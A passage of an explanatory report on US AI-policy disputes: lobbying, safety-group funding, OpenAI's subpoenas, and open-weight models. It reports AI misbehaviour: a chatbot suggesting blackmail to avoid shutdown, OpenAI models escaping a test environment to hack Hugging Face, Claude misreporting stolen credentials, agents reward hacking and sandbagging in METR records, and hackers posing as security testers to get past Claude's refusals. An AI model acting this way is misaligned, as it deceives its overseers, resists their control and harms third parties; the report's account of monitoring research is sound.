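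Meanwhile, the investors were preparing to spend far more on elections than anyone had spent on lobbying in Sacramento. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Conway also backed it. Meta set up its own committees. TechCrunch put the combined sum from Meta, venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, and wealthy individuals such as Brockman at hundreds of millions of dollars, and said that the same forces had pushed for the moratorium. By comparison, two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the California legislature across all their bills in the first half of 2025, according to state filings that Mowshowitz quotes.

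These sums show who was trying hardest to influence AI policy with money at that point, and it wasn't the people who wrote SB 53. But under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, trying to influence policy isn't enough to count as capture. The moratorium, which lost by 98 votes, would have been a plausible case of capture through deregulation if it had passed.

### Research on capture through deregulation

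The AI Accountability Lab's May 2026 study, whose first author is Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, is the fullest attempt to catalogue this kind of influence. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and listed 27 ways companies can influence it. These include lobbying, revolving doors, breaking existing laws, hyping products and "playing victim", which means publicly complaining that rules are unfair. The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles.

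They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that members of the team had put together. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. The team began with 24,629 search results, kept Reuters articles with certain words in the title, such as "antitrust", "regulat-" or the names of large companies, and took a sample of those that seemed relevant. Two people separately read each article and marked every mechanism they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any case they couldn't agree on.

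The final count was 249 cases, 79 in the first group and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 of the 100 articles contained none. In 49 articles, the team also found arguments that served to justify the companies' conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

These numbers don't measure how captured AI policy is, and Birhane and her co-authors say plainly that they weren't trying to measure that. The results also depended heavily on which articles they selected, since lobbying appears in 40 percent of the articles the team collected itself and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The initial disagreement between readers suggests that another team might have reached quite a different total. The list of capture mechanisms also includes arguments, so an official who repeats an industry's position is counted whether or not the official is right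 or any rule changes as a result.

The study still helps rebut the assumption, common among Anthropic's accusers, that capture always produces more regulation. But the researchers include Anthropic in what they call "Big AI", not among the victims, and one of their 27 mechanisms is "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety while doing little about it. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, before SB 53 took its final form and before Sacks's attack.

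*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) will make Anthropic's defenders more uncomfortable, since it uses the company's SB 1047 letter as evidence. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge both have posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety center in Berkeley, so they aren't outsiders who dismiss the subject. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about how file-sharing programs let people get around copyright. Technology can help a company avoid an existing law, or it can help change future laws. Yew and Judge argue that safety research can help change future laws.

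Their best example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies describe the same science as too young. OpenAI made that argument in 2023, and Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of the field was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary promises look more scientific, while companies can keep arguing that it is too early for binding rules. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a small, controlled fire to stop a large one.

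A company could honestly hold both positions, because a test can be good enough to guide its own decisions but too crude for the state to use in deciding whether to fine someone. Yew and Judge grant that safety techniques may well work, and say they are describing what the techniques do for companies, whatever anyone intends. They lack evidence that the argument persuaded a particular legislator. The letters about SB 1047 fill part of that gap, because the committee made many of the changes that Anthropic wanted.

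SB 53 fits their description fairly well. It holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, which turns a voluntary standard into law without the state deciding what the standard should contain. Anyone who thinks such frameworks are too weak can see SB 53 as a victory for the industry, led by Anthropic. The company's 2026 proposals for outside evaluators and powers to block releases are harder to explain this way.

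### Why the countercharge doesn't settle the matter

None of this shows that Sacks was wrong about Anthropic. Two groups can try to capture the same government, and an investor in AI startups may be the first to notice a rule that would hurt them. His investments are a good reason not to take his word for it, but anyone can check a letter, a date or a vote without trusting him.

Anthropic's defenders also weaken their own position if they press the countercharge too hard. If owning shares in AI companies disqualifies Sacks from judging AI regulation, it also disqualifies Amodei and Clark, whose stakes in a single company are easier to connect with a single law. Encode and the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bills, had no model to sell, but their funders' interests could be questioned in the same way.

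## The reply about who funds safety groups

In early November 2025, less than a month after his post about Anthropic, Sacks wrote on X that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own, and he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors linked to effective altruism. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher whom Krishnan had listed among the critics safety groups should engage with.

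Weiss-Blatt has spent years mapping what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem. She counts hundreds of groups and estimates their funding at more than $1 billion. She argues that much of it comes from four people: Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asks journalists to tell readers who pays for the warnings they quote. Her request is reasonable and much milder than Sacks's conclusion.

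### How the total reached a billion dollars

In an X post saved in *Test Information Space*, an online bookmark collection, Weiss-Blatt explains the arithmetic. She started from two summaries of public data, one totaling $500 million and the other $883 million. Neither included $665 million that the Future of Life Institute had received, so she added it to both.

| | Lower summary | Higher summary |
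|---|---|---|
| Original total | $500 million | $883 million |
| With the institute's $665 million | $1,165 million | $1,548 million |
| The institute's share of the new total | 57% | 43% |

Neither summary's total reaches $1 billion without the institute's money, nearly all of which seems to have come from one gift. In 2021 Buterin gave the institute a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that the institute sold the coins for around $500 million and that Buterin had expected them to raise no more than $10 million to $25 million. The difference between $500 million and $665 million probably comes from valuing a volatile coin on different dates. Even at the lower value, her totals would be about $1 billion and $1.4 billion, so the headline number still holds.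 But it counts what the institute received, and an organisation can take many years to spend a gift that large.

Buterin has since said that he is no longer closely aligned with the institute. He complained that it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI, and he thought some of its proposed safeguards were too fragile. The largest gift in the total therefore came from someone who disapproves of what the institute did afterward, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network takes orders from its donors.

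Published grant data supports Weiss-Blatt's claim that funding is concentrated. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million. That is two thirds of the lower total she gives and 38 percent of the higher one, a very large share for a single funder. She also calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor, which is hard to reconcile with the Shiba Inu gift, worth more than $336 million by either valuation. She could still be right, because grants for policy work and training may make Open Philanthropy's total much higher.

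Her map mixes very different things. Roytburg notes that it includes university labs, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. The billion includes both lobbyists' salaries and grants to students who study the inside of neural networks. People in the field first published a similar map of their own in 2023. *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts the entries into 16 categories. Two of these are advocacy and governance, and the others include funders, podcasts, career support, forecasting and several kinds of research. The groups in Sacks's "complex" are therefore listed publicly, and most of the entries don't lobby.

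The number has grown since. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article about a Bull Moose Project report. According to the report, a network around Moskovitz's foundation has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. These sums presumably include giving unrelated to AI, since Moskovitz's foundation also funds global health and donors who pledge whole fortunes rarely tie them to one cause.

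Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, argues that AI safety gets too little money. It says philanthropists spent about $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023 alone, which is roughly six to ten times Weiss-Blatt's higher total for AI safety over many years. The foundation was trying to attract other donors when it made this comparison, so it had a reason to make AI safety look underfunded. But a billion dollars over a decade is normal for a cause with a few very rich supporters, and the amount doesn't show whether anyone hid the money or used it to direct the groups.

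### The poll from China and the United States

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways, and attributing the gap to any one of them would require more evidence. The Chinese government promotes AI and controls the press, and people there may hesitate to criticise a national priority. Americans have argued publicly for two decades about how social media companies use their data and affect their children.

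The figures match a multi-country Ipsos survey published in Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Americans answered much like people in other rich Western countries. The figure was 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, compared with 80 percent in Indonesia. Even if donations to American nonprofits explain the American result, the Dutch result needs another explanation.

An earlier round of the survey is stronger evidence against Sacks. In 2022, Ipsos found that 78 percent of respondents in China and 35 percent in the United States were favourable to AI. That was before ChatGPT, the letter asking for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. After the most visible part of the campaign, the figures were 83 and 39 percent. The gap had grown by only one point, from 43 to 44, and Americans had become slightly more favourable to AI. The increase was larger in Canada,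 so the warnings might still have slowed the American one, but Sacks offered no evidence that they did.

Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, gave Roytburg another reason to doubt the story. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction scenarios that the billionaires discuss. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If donors had paid for a campaign to make Americans fear Godlike AI, it had mostly failed, and Americans distrusted AI for other reasons.

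### What the funder and its defenders said

Open Philanthropy did not dispute the amounts. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that much of the organisation's work was about scientific progress for that reason. The spokesperson said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. This reply answers the accusation that the funder hates technology, but it does not address whether one organisation should pay for so much of a field, which was the more reasonable worry behind Krishnan's question about who funds forecasters.

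Adelstein called the movement "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made it sound. He also argued that AI developers themselves see a few percent chance that AI could cause human extinction, and that "the fact that some wealthy people agree" is no argument against it. He is right that a donor's wealth can't make a claim false. But money does affect how often people hear a claim, and a legislator who hears it from ten groups may not realise that one foundation funds seven of them. Weiss-Blatt's request that journalists mention funders would help with this even if every warning were correct.

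She also accuses the movement of hiding its purpose. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that effective altruists recruited people with appeals about malaria nets and then steered them towards AI risk. As evidence, she quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", and Yudkowsky, who wrote the same year that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. Someone who joined to help the poor and later felt misled has a fair complaint. However, Alexander and Yudkowsky were discussing how to present the movement to newcomers, on forums that anyone could read. By her own account, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area in 2016, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours called AI the world's most pressing problem. Since 2023 the safety groups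 have spoken publicly about AI risk.

Weiss-Blatt says the ecosystem is "top down" and not a grassroots movement. Encode's history only partly fits this description. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, told 80,000 Hours that she started the group in 2020, at 15, because she feared that courts and other institutions would rely on unreliable algorithms. Friends who believed in catastrophic risk failed to persuade her. She changed her mind only after using ChatGPT in her first year of college, so she did not start Encode to spread the donors' fears.

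But she also said that Encode had moved away from its network of unpaid student volunteers because it was hard to turn their work into political results. Professional staff now do most of the work, and she thinks it would be almost impossible to claim honestly to be the voice of the people. The groups Encode now brings together formed their views independently of Moskovitz. They include conservative family organisations, performers worried about cloned voices, and mothers whose children died after using AI companions.

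### OpenAI's subpoenas

Since the summer, OpenAI had been pursuing a separate suspicion that Elon Musk was paying the same groups. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, later started its competitor xAI, and was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. During 2025 its lawyers used this case to send subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to Encode and six other nonprofits. The six included the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

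One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena as Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees, was sitting down to dinner with his wife (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). On 19 August, Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, got a text from his roommate about a man at the door with legal documents (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston's group had published a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell his story, which he posted on X on 10 October, because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill.

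Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the nine requests sent to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Six were about Musk and people OpenAI connected with him. They covered any part he had played in founding Encode, his donations to it, his February 2025 bid to buy OpenAI and an open letter about the company's restructuring. Two of the six also covered contacts with Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015 and had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid.

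The other three requests went much further. OpenAI asked for:

- the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates
- all documents and messages about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and messages about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

Calvin received this while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a bill that protects whistleblowers. The last request would have covered his private messages about the bill with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

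Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed Encode because it had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, its funding was "not fully disclosed", and it seemed odd to him for a safety organisation to side with Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He called subpoenas routine and said "all" was standard language that lawyers on both sides later negotiate down. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that this one had phoned Calvin beforehand. On The Midas Project, he said that newly formed groups had campaigned in support of Musk's position and that this raised questions about their funding.

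Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, made the financial suspicion more explicit, saying in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held equity in its competitors. That is a fair question about any political campaign, and it resembles what critics ask about Anthropic's investors. But OpenAI's evidence was thin. It suspected a connection with Musk partly because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house that belonged to a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

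Calvin replied that Musk didn't fund Encode, had never spoken to it and had nothing to do with SB 53. He accepted that OpenAI could argue it was acting in good faith when it asked Encode about Musk, but not when it demanded Calvin's private messages about a bill. He believed OpenAI was using the Musk case to intimidate its critics. He also pointed to a letter in which OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. This would have exempted OpenAI from much of SB 53, so Kwon understated its effect by calling it "harmonisation".

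Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, it demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. His organisation, The Midas Project, hadn't filed anything in the Musk case. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, insurers then refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, and Johnston said that making a group uninsurable is another way to restrict what it says.

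Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, gave the most useful legal criticism. He noted that Encode was not a party to the case. It had only filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court, and that brief already included information about its funding. He knew of three other subpoenaed groups that had filed no brief. All of them had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and had also publicly criticised Musk. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of these groups on a letter against the restructuring, but his factual points are easy to check, and Kwon's replies didn't address them.

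Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, likewise accused OpenAI of intimidation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised some of its safety work but criticised "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". The journalist Timothy B. Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, but he wasn't sure that would be any better. Mowshowitz considered the request about Musk's donations fairly reasonable and most of the other requests far too broad.

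Criticism also came from within OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" that "this doesn't seem great". Achiam believed Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he said the company had plenty of public material to fight him with and many constructive ways to debate SB 53. He warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", but Kwon did not apologise.

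Encode objected formally and handed over nothing. Calvin said that OpenAI never answered the objection and that a magistrate judge had rebuked the company for how it gathered evidence in the wider case. Kwon wrote that the period for collecting evidence had closed, "and that's that". He acknowledged that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and he gave no evidence that Musk had paid Encode or The Midas Project. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Musk's claims and sent them to a jury trial in late April. So Encode had at least supported a case that the court took seriously, and it had its own reasons to do so, because many people who work on AI safety opposed the restructuring.

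### What nonprofits must disclose

Kwon was right that Encode's funding was not fully public, but the same is true of most American nonprofits. They must file an annual tax return that anyone can read, with their income, their spending and the pay of senior staff. The rules about donors depend on the type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Must it name large donors to the tax authority? | Does the public see the names? |
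|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | No, since 2020 | No |

A 501(c)(3) charity can offer its donors a tax deduction but can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit, take some part in elections and keep its donors secret. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, is a 501(c)(4) group. So is Build American AI, which campaigns for light regulation and has links to the super PAC Leading the Future. Both sides can therefore hide donors in the kind of organisation that does the most political work.

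One argument for donor privacy is that people may be afraid to support an unpopular cause if officials know their names. The Supreme Court relied on this argument in 2021 when it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their lists of major donors. Page relied on the same principle when he wrote that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. For example, a small donor to Encode might not have wanted OpenAI's lawyers to get their name through the subpoenas.

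Outsiders can still trace a lot of the money through funders' records. Private foundations must list every grant they make, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants in a searchable database. Tallinn's main grant programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also publishes its grant recommendations. Weiss-Blatt herself says that the summaries behind her billion-dollar total used "publicly available data", so that money isn't secret, although there might be secret donations on top of it.

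The public still can't find out who gives to the 501(c)(4) groups, or who is behind a gift from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity through which people can give without being named. Informal pressure leaves no record either. Some people who work on AI safety have complained for years that Open Philanthropy avoids grantees who might embarrass it, so groups learn to be careful without being told. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues described this softer kind of influence, which a grants database can't confirm or rule out.

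### Donors with shares in Anthropic

The accusers' best remaining argument is that the donors invested in Anthropic. The Inquirer reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors. Bankman-Fried's companies put in about $500 million before they collapsed, and the bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. In her Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt calls these same three people responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations. Open Philanthropy is also connected to Anthropic through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work for the company in 2025.

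The nonprofits have no model to sell, but that doesn't answer the accusation if their main donors own part of a company that sells one. Moskovitz's foundation declined to comment to the reporter, and Tallinn didn't respond. Anthropic said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

The dates and the sums both make a simple profit motive unlikely. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so Moskovitz can't have started funding the field to protect his shares. Suppose a donor owns a fraction s of a company and gives D dollars to groups that lobby for a rule. The donor profits only if the rule raises the company's value by more than D / s. With an illustrative stake of 1 percent and Open Philanthropy's $336 million in research grants, the rule would have to raise Anthropic's value by more than $33.6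 billion. SB 53 could hardly produce a gain of that size, because its compliance costs are small and fall on Anthropic and its large rivals alike.

A conflict of interest can still distort judgement when nobody is plotting to profit, though, and here it is more likely to lead to leniency towards AI companies. A donor with shares in Anthropic has a reason to prefer groups that want to regulate AI companies over groups that want to stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would seriously hurt them. This is close to Shapira's complaint about Anthropic and the reverse of what Sacks alleged. A donor can give up personal profit by moving the shares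 to a charity, but the charity's budget will then depend on how well Anthropic does.

The problem has grown since 2025. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and raises the concern that the company's own people will soon fund the organisations meant to oversee it. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to the movement, estimates that the OpenAI and Anthropic shares that staff and others have pledged to philanthropy would be worth well over $100 billion if the companies go public above their latest valuations. That would be roughly a hundred times the total that Sacks complained about. If even a small part goes to safety groups, most of their money could come from people who got rich by building AI.

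The same article reports that more than 1,200 employees of the two companies signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their employers. People who cared only about the price of their shares would be unlikely to ask for that. Still, a watchdog that depends on donated Anthropic shares will have to work hard to persuade anyone that it is independent, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 reply contains little that would help.

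### Paying online creators

In April 2026 Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post* reported that some safety groups had begun using their money to reach the general public, after a decade of trying to convince universities, AI labs and governments. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received only about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and stated in the application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

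An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators. Sixty percent of what they published during the fellowship had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. Most were new to the subject, and one had previously made videos about novels. At the closing event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz told them about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot had suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

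These payments are closer to Sacks's "propaganda money" than anything he cited in November 2025. Donors were paying for public persuasion, and at least one successful creator was choosing the most frightening word available. But the institute's programme began in 2025, after Ipsos collected the figures Sacks quoted, so it can't have caused them. The programme is also small compared with the $500 million from Buterin's coins, which would take the institute more than 400 years to spend at $100,000 a month.

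The sponsors also did not always get the opinion they might have wanted. ControlAI had paid SciShow, whose host Hank Green said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views about AI. He told Tiku that he took the warnings seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

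## The reply about open models and open research

On 13 November 2025, a month after Sacks's post, Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations with little human help. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote that AI was "going to destroy us - sooner than we think" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow", according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*. Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him accusing Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". He had made much the same charge in 2023.

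### What Anthropic reported

The hackers had built software around Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A human operator picked a target, and the software split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but the operators told it they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

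Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the main stages. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude also falsely claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

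Security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's report on the attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations find out whether the same attackers have been inside their networks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to intervene.

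Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and research labs. He also said that people had built the attackers' software and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The figure of 80 to 90 percent therefore describes only the work done once the software existed. Even so, Klein thought the same attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

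Others doubted the Chinese connection. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected state hackers to build something in-house rather than use an American company's closely watched model, and she suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #143* that they simply used Claude because it was the best tool for the job. He thought an open model would have done worse, but that open models would reach Claude's level sometime in 2026.

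LeCun had some reason to call the study dubious, since the public had to take most of it on trust, but his account of its purpose is much less convincing. Anthropic never mentions open-weight models in the report and doesn't ask for a law. Murphy, not Anthropic, used the report to argue for regulation. Anthropic recommends that security teams try using AI for defence, that companies share information about threats, and that AI platforms keep investing in safeguards. The hackers had also talked their way past the safeguards of a closed model, so the attack is a strange example to use in a campaign against open ones.

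Mowshowitz's forecast held up fairly well. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK government's AI Security Institute had compared open and closed models on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Anthropic caught the hackers in September 2025, so by mid-2026 anyone could download a model with roughly the skills they had used. Tests of separate skills can't show whether the model could carry out a whole operation. The institute estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

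### Papers, tools and data

People in the dispute used the word "open" for several things without distinguishing them. Researchers can publish a paper, which shares an idea. They can release software or data, which lets others repeat a test or run a new one. Or they can release a model's weights, which gives the model's abilities to anyone who downloads them. Someone can support publishing papers and software but oppose releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

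Safety researchers shared a good deal of their work openly in 2025. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, released *MALT* (2025), a collection of records of AI agents working on its test tasks. In some records the agents are reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing what the test is for. In others they are sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than they could. METR had started to use AI monitors to catch such behaviour, but had no confirmed cases to check the monitors against. Its staff reviewed records by hand and added many harmless runs for comparison, so anyone can now measure how often a monitor misses such behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. Mowshowitz noted that simple monitors already do pretty well.

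In the same month, Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests how AI models behave in awkward situations. One AI model acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another scores the conversation. Researchers ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions and saw deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can run the same kind of test on Claude, and the UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its own research, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

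In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. The software draws a graph of some of the steps by which a language model arrives at its output. It has to read the numbers inside the model as it runs, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on Claude. The release therefore supports the critics' case as much as Anthropic's, since the company gave the tool away but people can use it only because other developers have released their weights. Anthropic hasn't released the weights of even an old model such as Claude 3 Opus, and Mowshowitz takes its reluctance as a sign that it thinks a leak would be quite bad.

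These releases are good evidence against the claim that safety researchers oppose open science, but weak evidence about LeCun's complaint. METR has no model to release. Anthropic's main product is access to its model, Claude, and it gave up little revenue by releasing its testing program and tracing software, which it doesn't sell.

### What a developer loses with the weights

People who use a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can screen those requests with classifiers (small AI models that look for signs of misuse), watch for suspicious patterns over time and close accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the hackers because their attack went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned their accounts and warned the organisations they had targeted.

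It could have done none of this if the hackers had been running a downloaded model on their own machines. They could also have left out the classifiers and trained the model a little further until it stopped refusing. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, researchers have shown that someone with the weights can always find a prompt that gets past the refusals, even without more training. A developer that learns of a new danger after the release can publish a safer version, but it can't take back the copies people already have.

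Safeguards on closed models fail too, as the hackers showed, so the extra risk from an open release is only the harm those safeguards would have prevented. If an equally capable open model is already available, the extra risk is smaller still. By the institute's hacking figures, keeping a model closed gives defenders perhaps 4 to 7 months before an open model catches up. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that Washington is wasting this time. While officials work on restricting access to models, the Trump administration has proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027.

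Supporters of open weights mostly accept the technical point but argue that openness does more good than harm. Researchers can examine and modify the inner workings of an open model, which they can't do with a closed one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Open models also give customers an alternative if a company raises its prices or withdraws a product.

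An incident in July 2026 tested the argument about defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, closed models didn't help Hugging Face defend itself, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This is the critics' best single case, because closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped contain it. But one incident can't show whether defenders would usually gain more than attackers from having the same model.

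### How far safety advocates wanted to go

LeCun was right that people had proposed restrictions. In September 2023 researchers led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some highly capable models of the near future might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy hired by the US State Department, went further and recommended that the government urgently consider outlawing publishing the weights of powerful models.

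The shutdown duty in SB 1047 alarmed people who release weights, and in June 2024 Wiener narrowed it to models that the developer still controlled. Developers of covered models would still have had to take reasonable care that cheap modifications of their models didn't lead to a catastrophe. That would have been a real burden on a company like Meta, which can't know what people will do with its models.

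By October 2025 some safety researchers had moved closer to the critics. Krishnan had complained about the movement's attitude to open source, and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he was "partly sympathetic". He thought it reasonable to say that models might at some point become too powerful to open-source, but it was "not at all clear to me where that point is". Mowshowitz quoted him in *AI #138 Part 2* and thought it obvious that such a point exists. He thought the hard question was how uncertain people must be about whether they have reached it before they start holding models back, since a release can't be undone.

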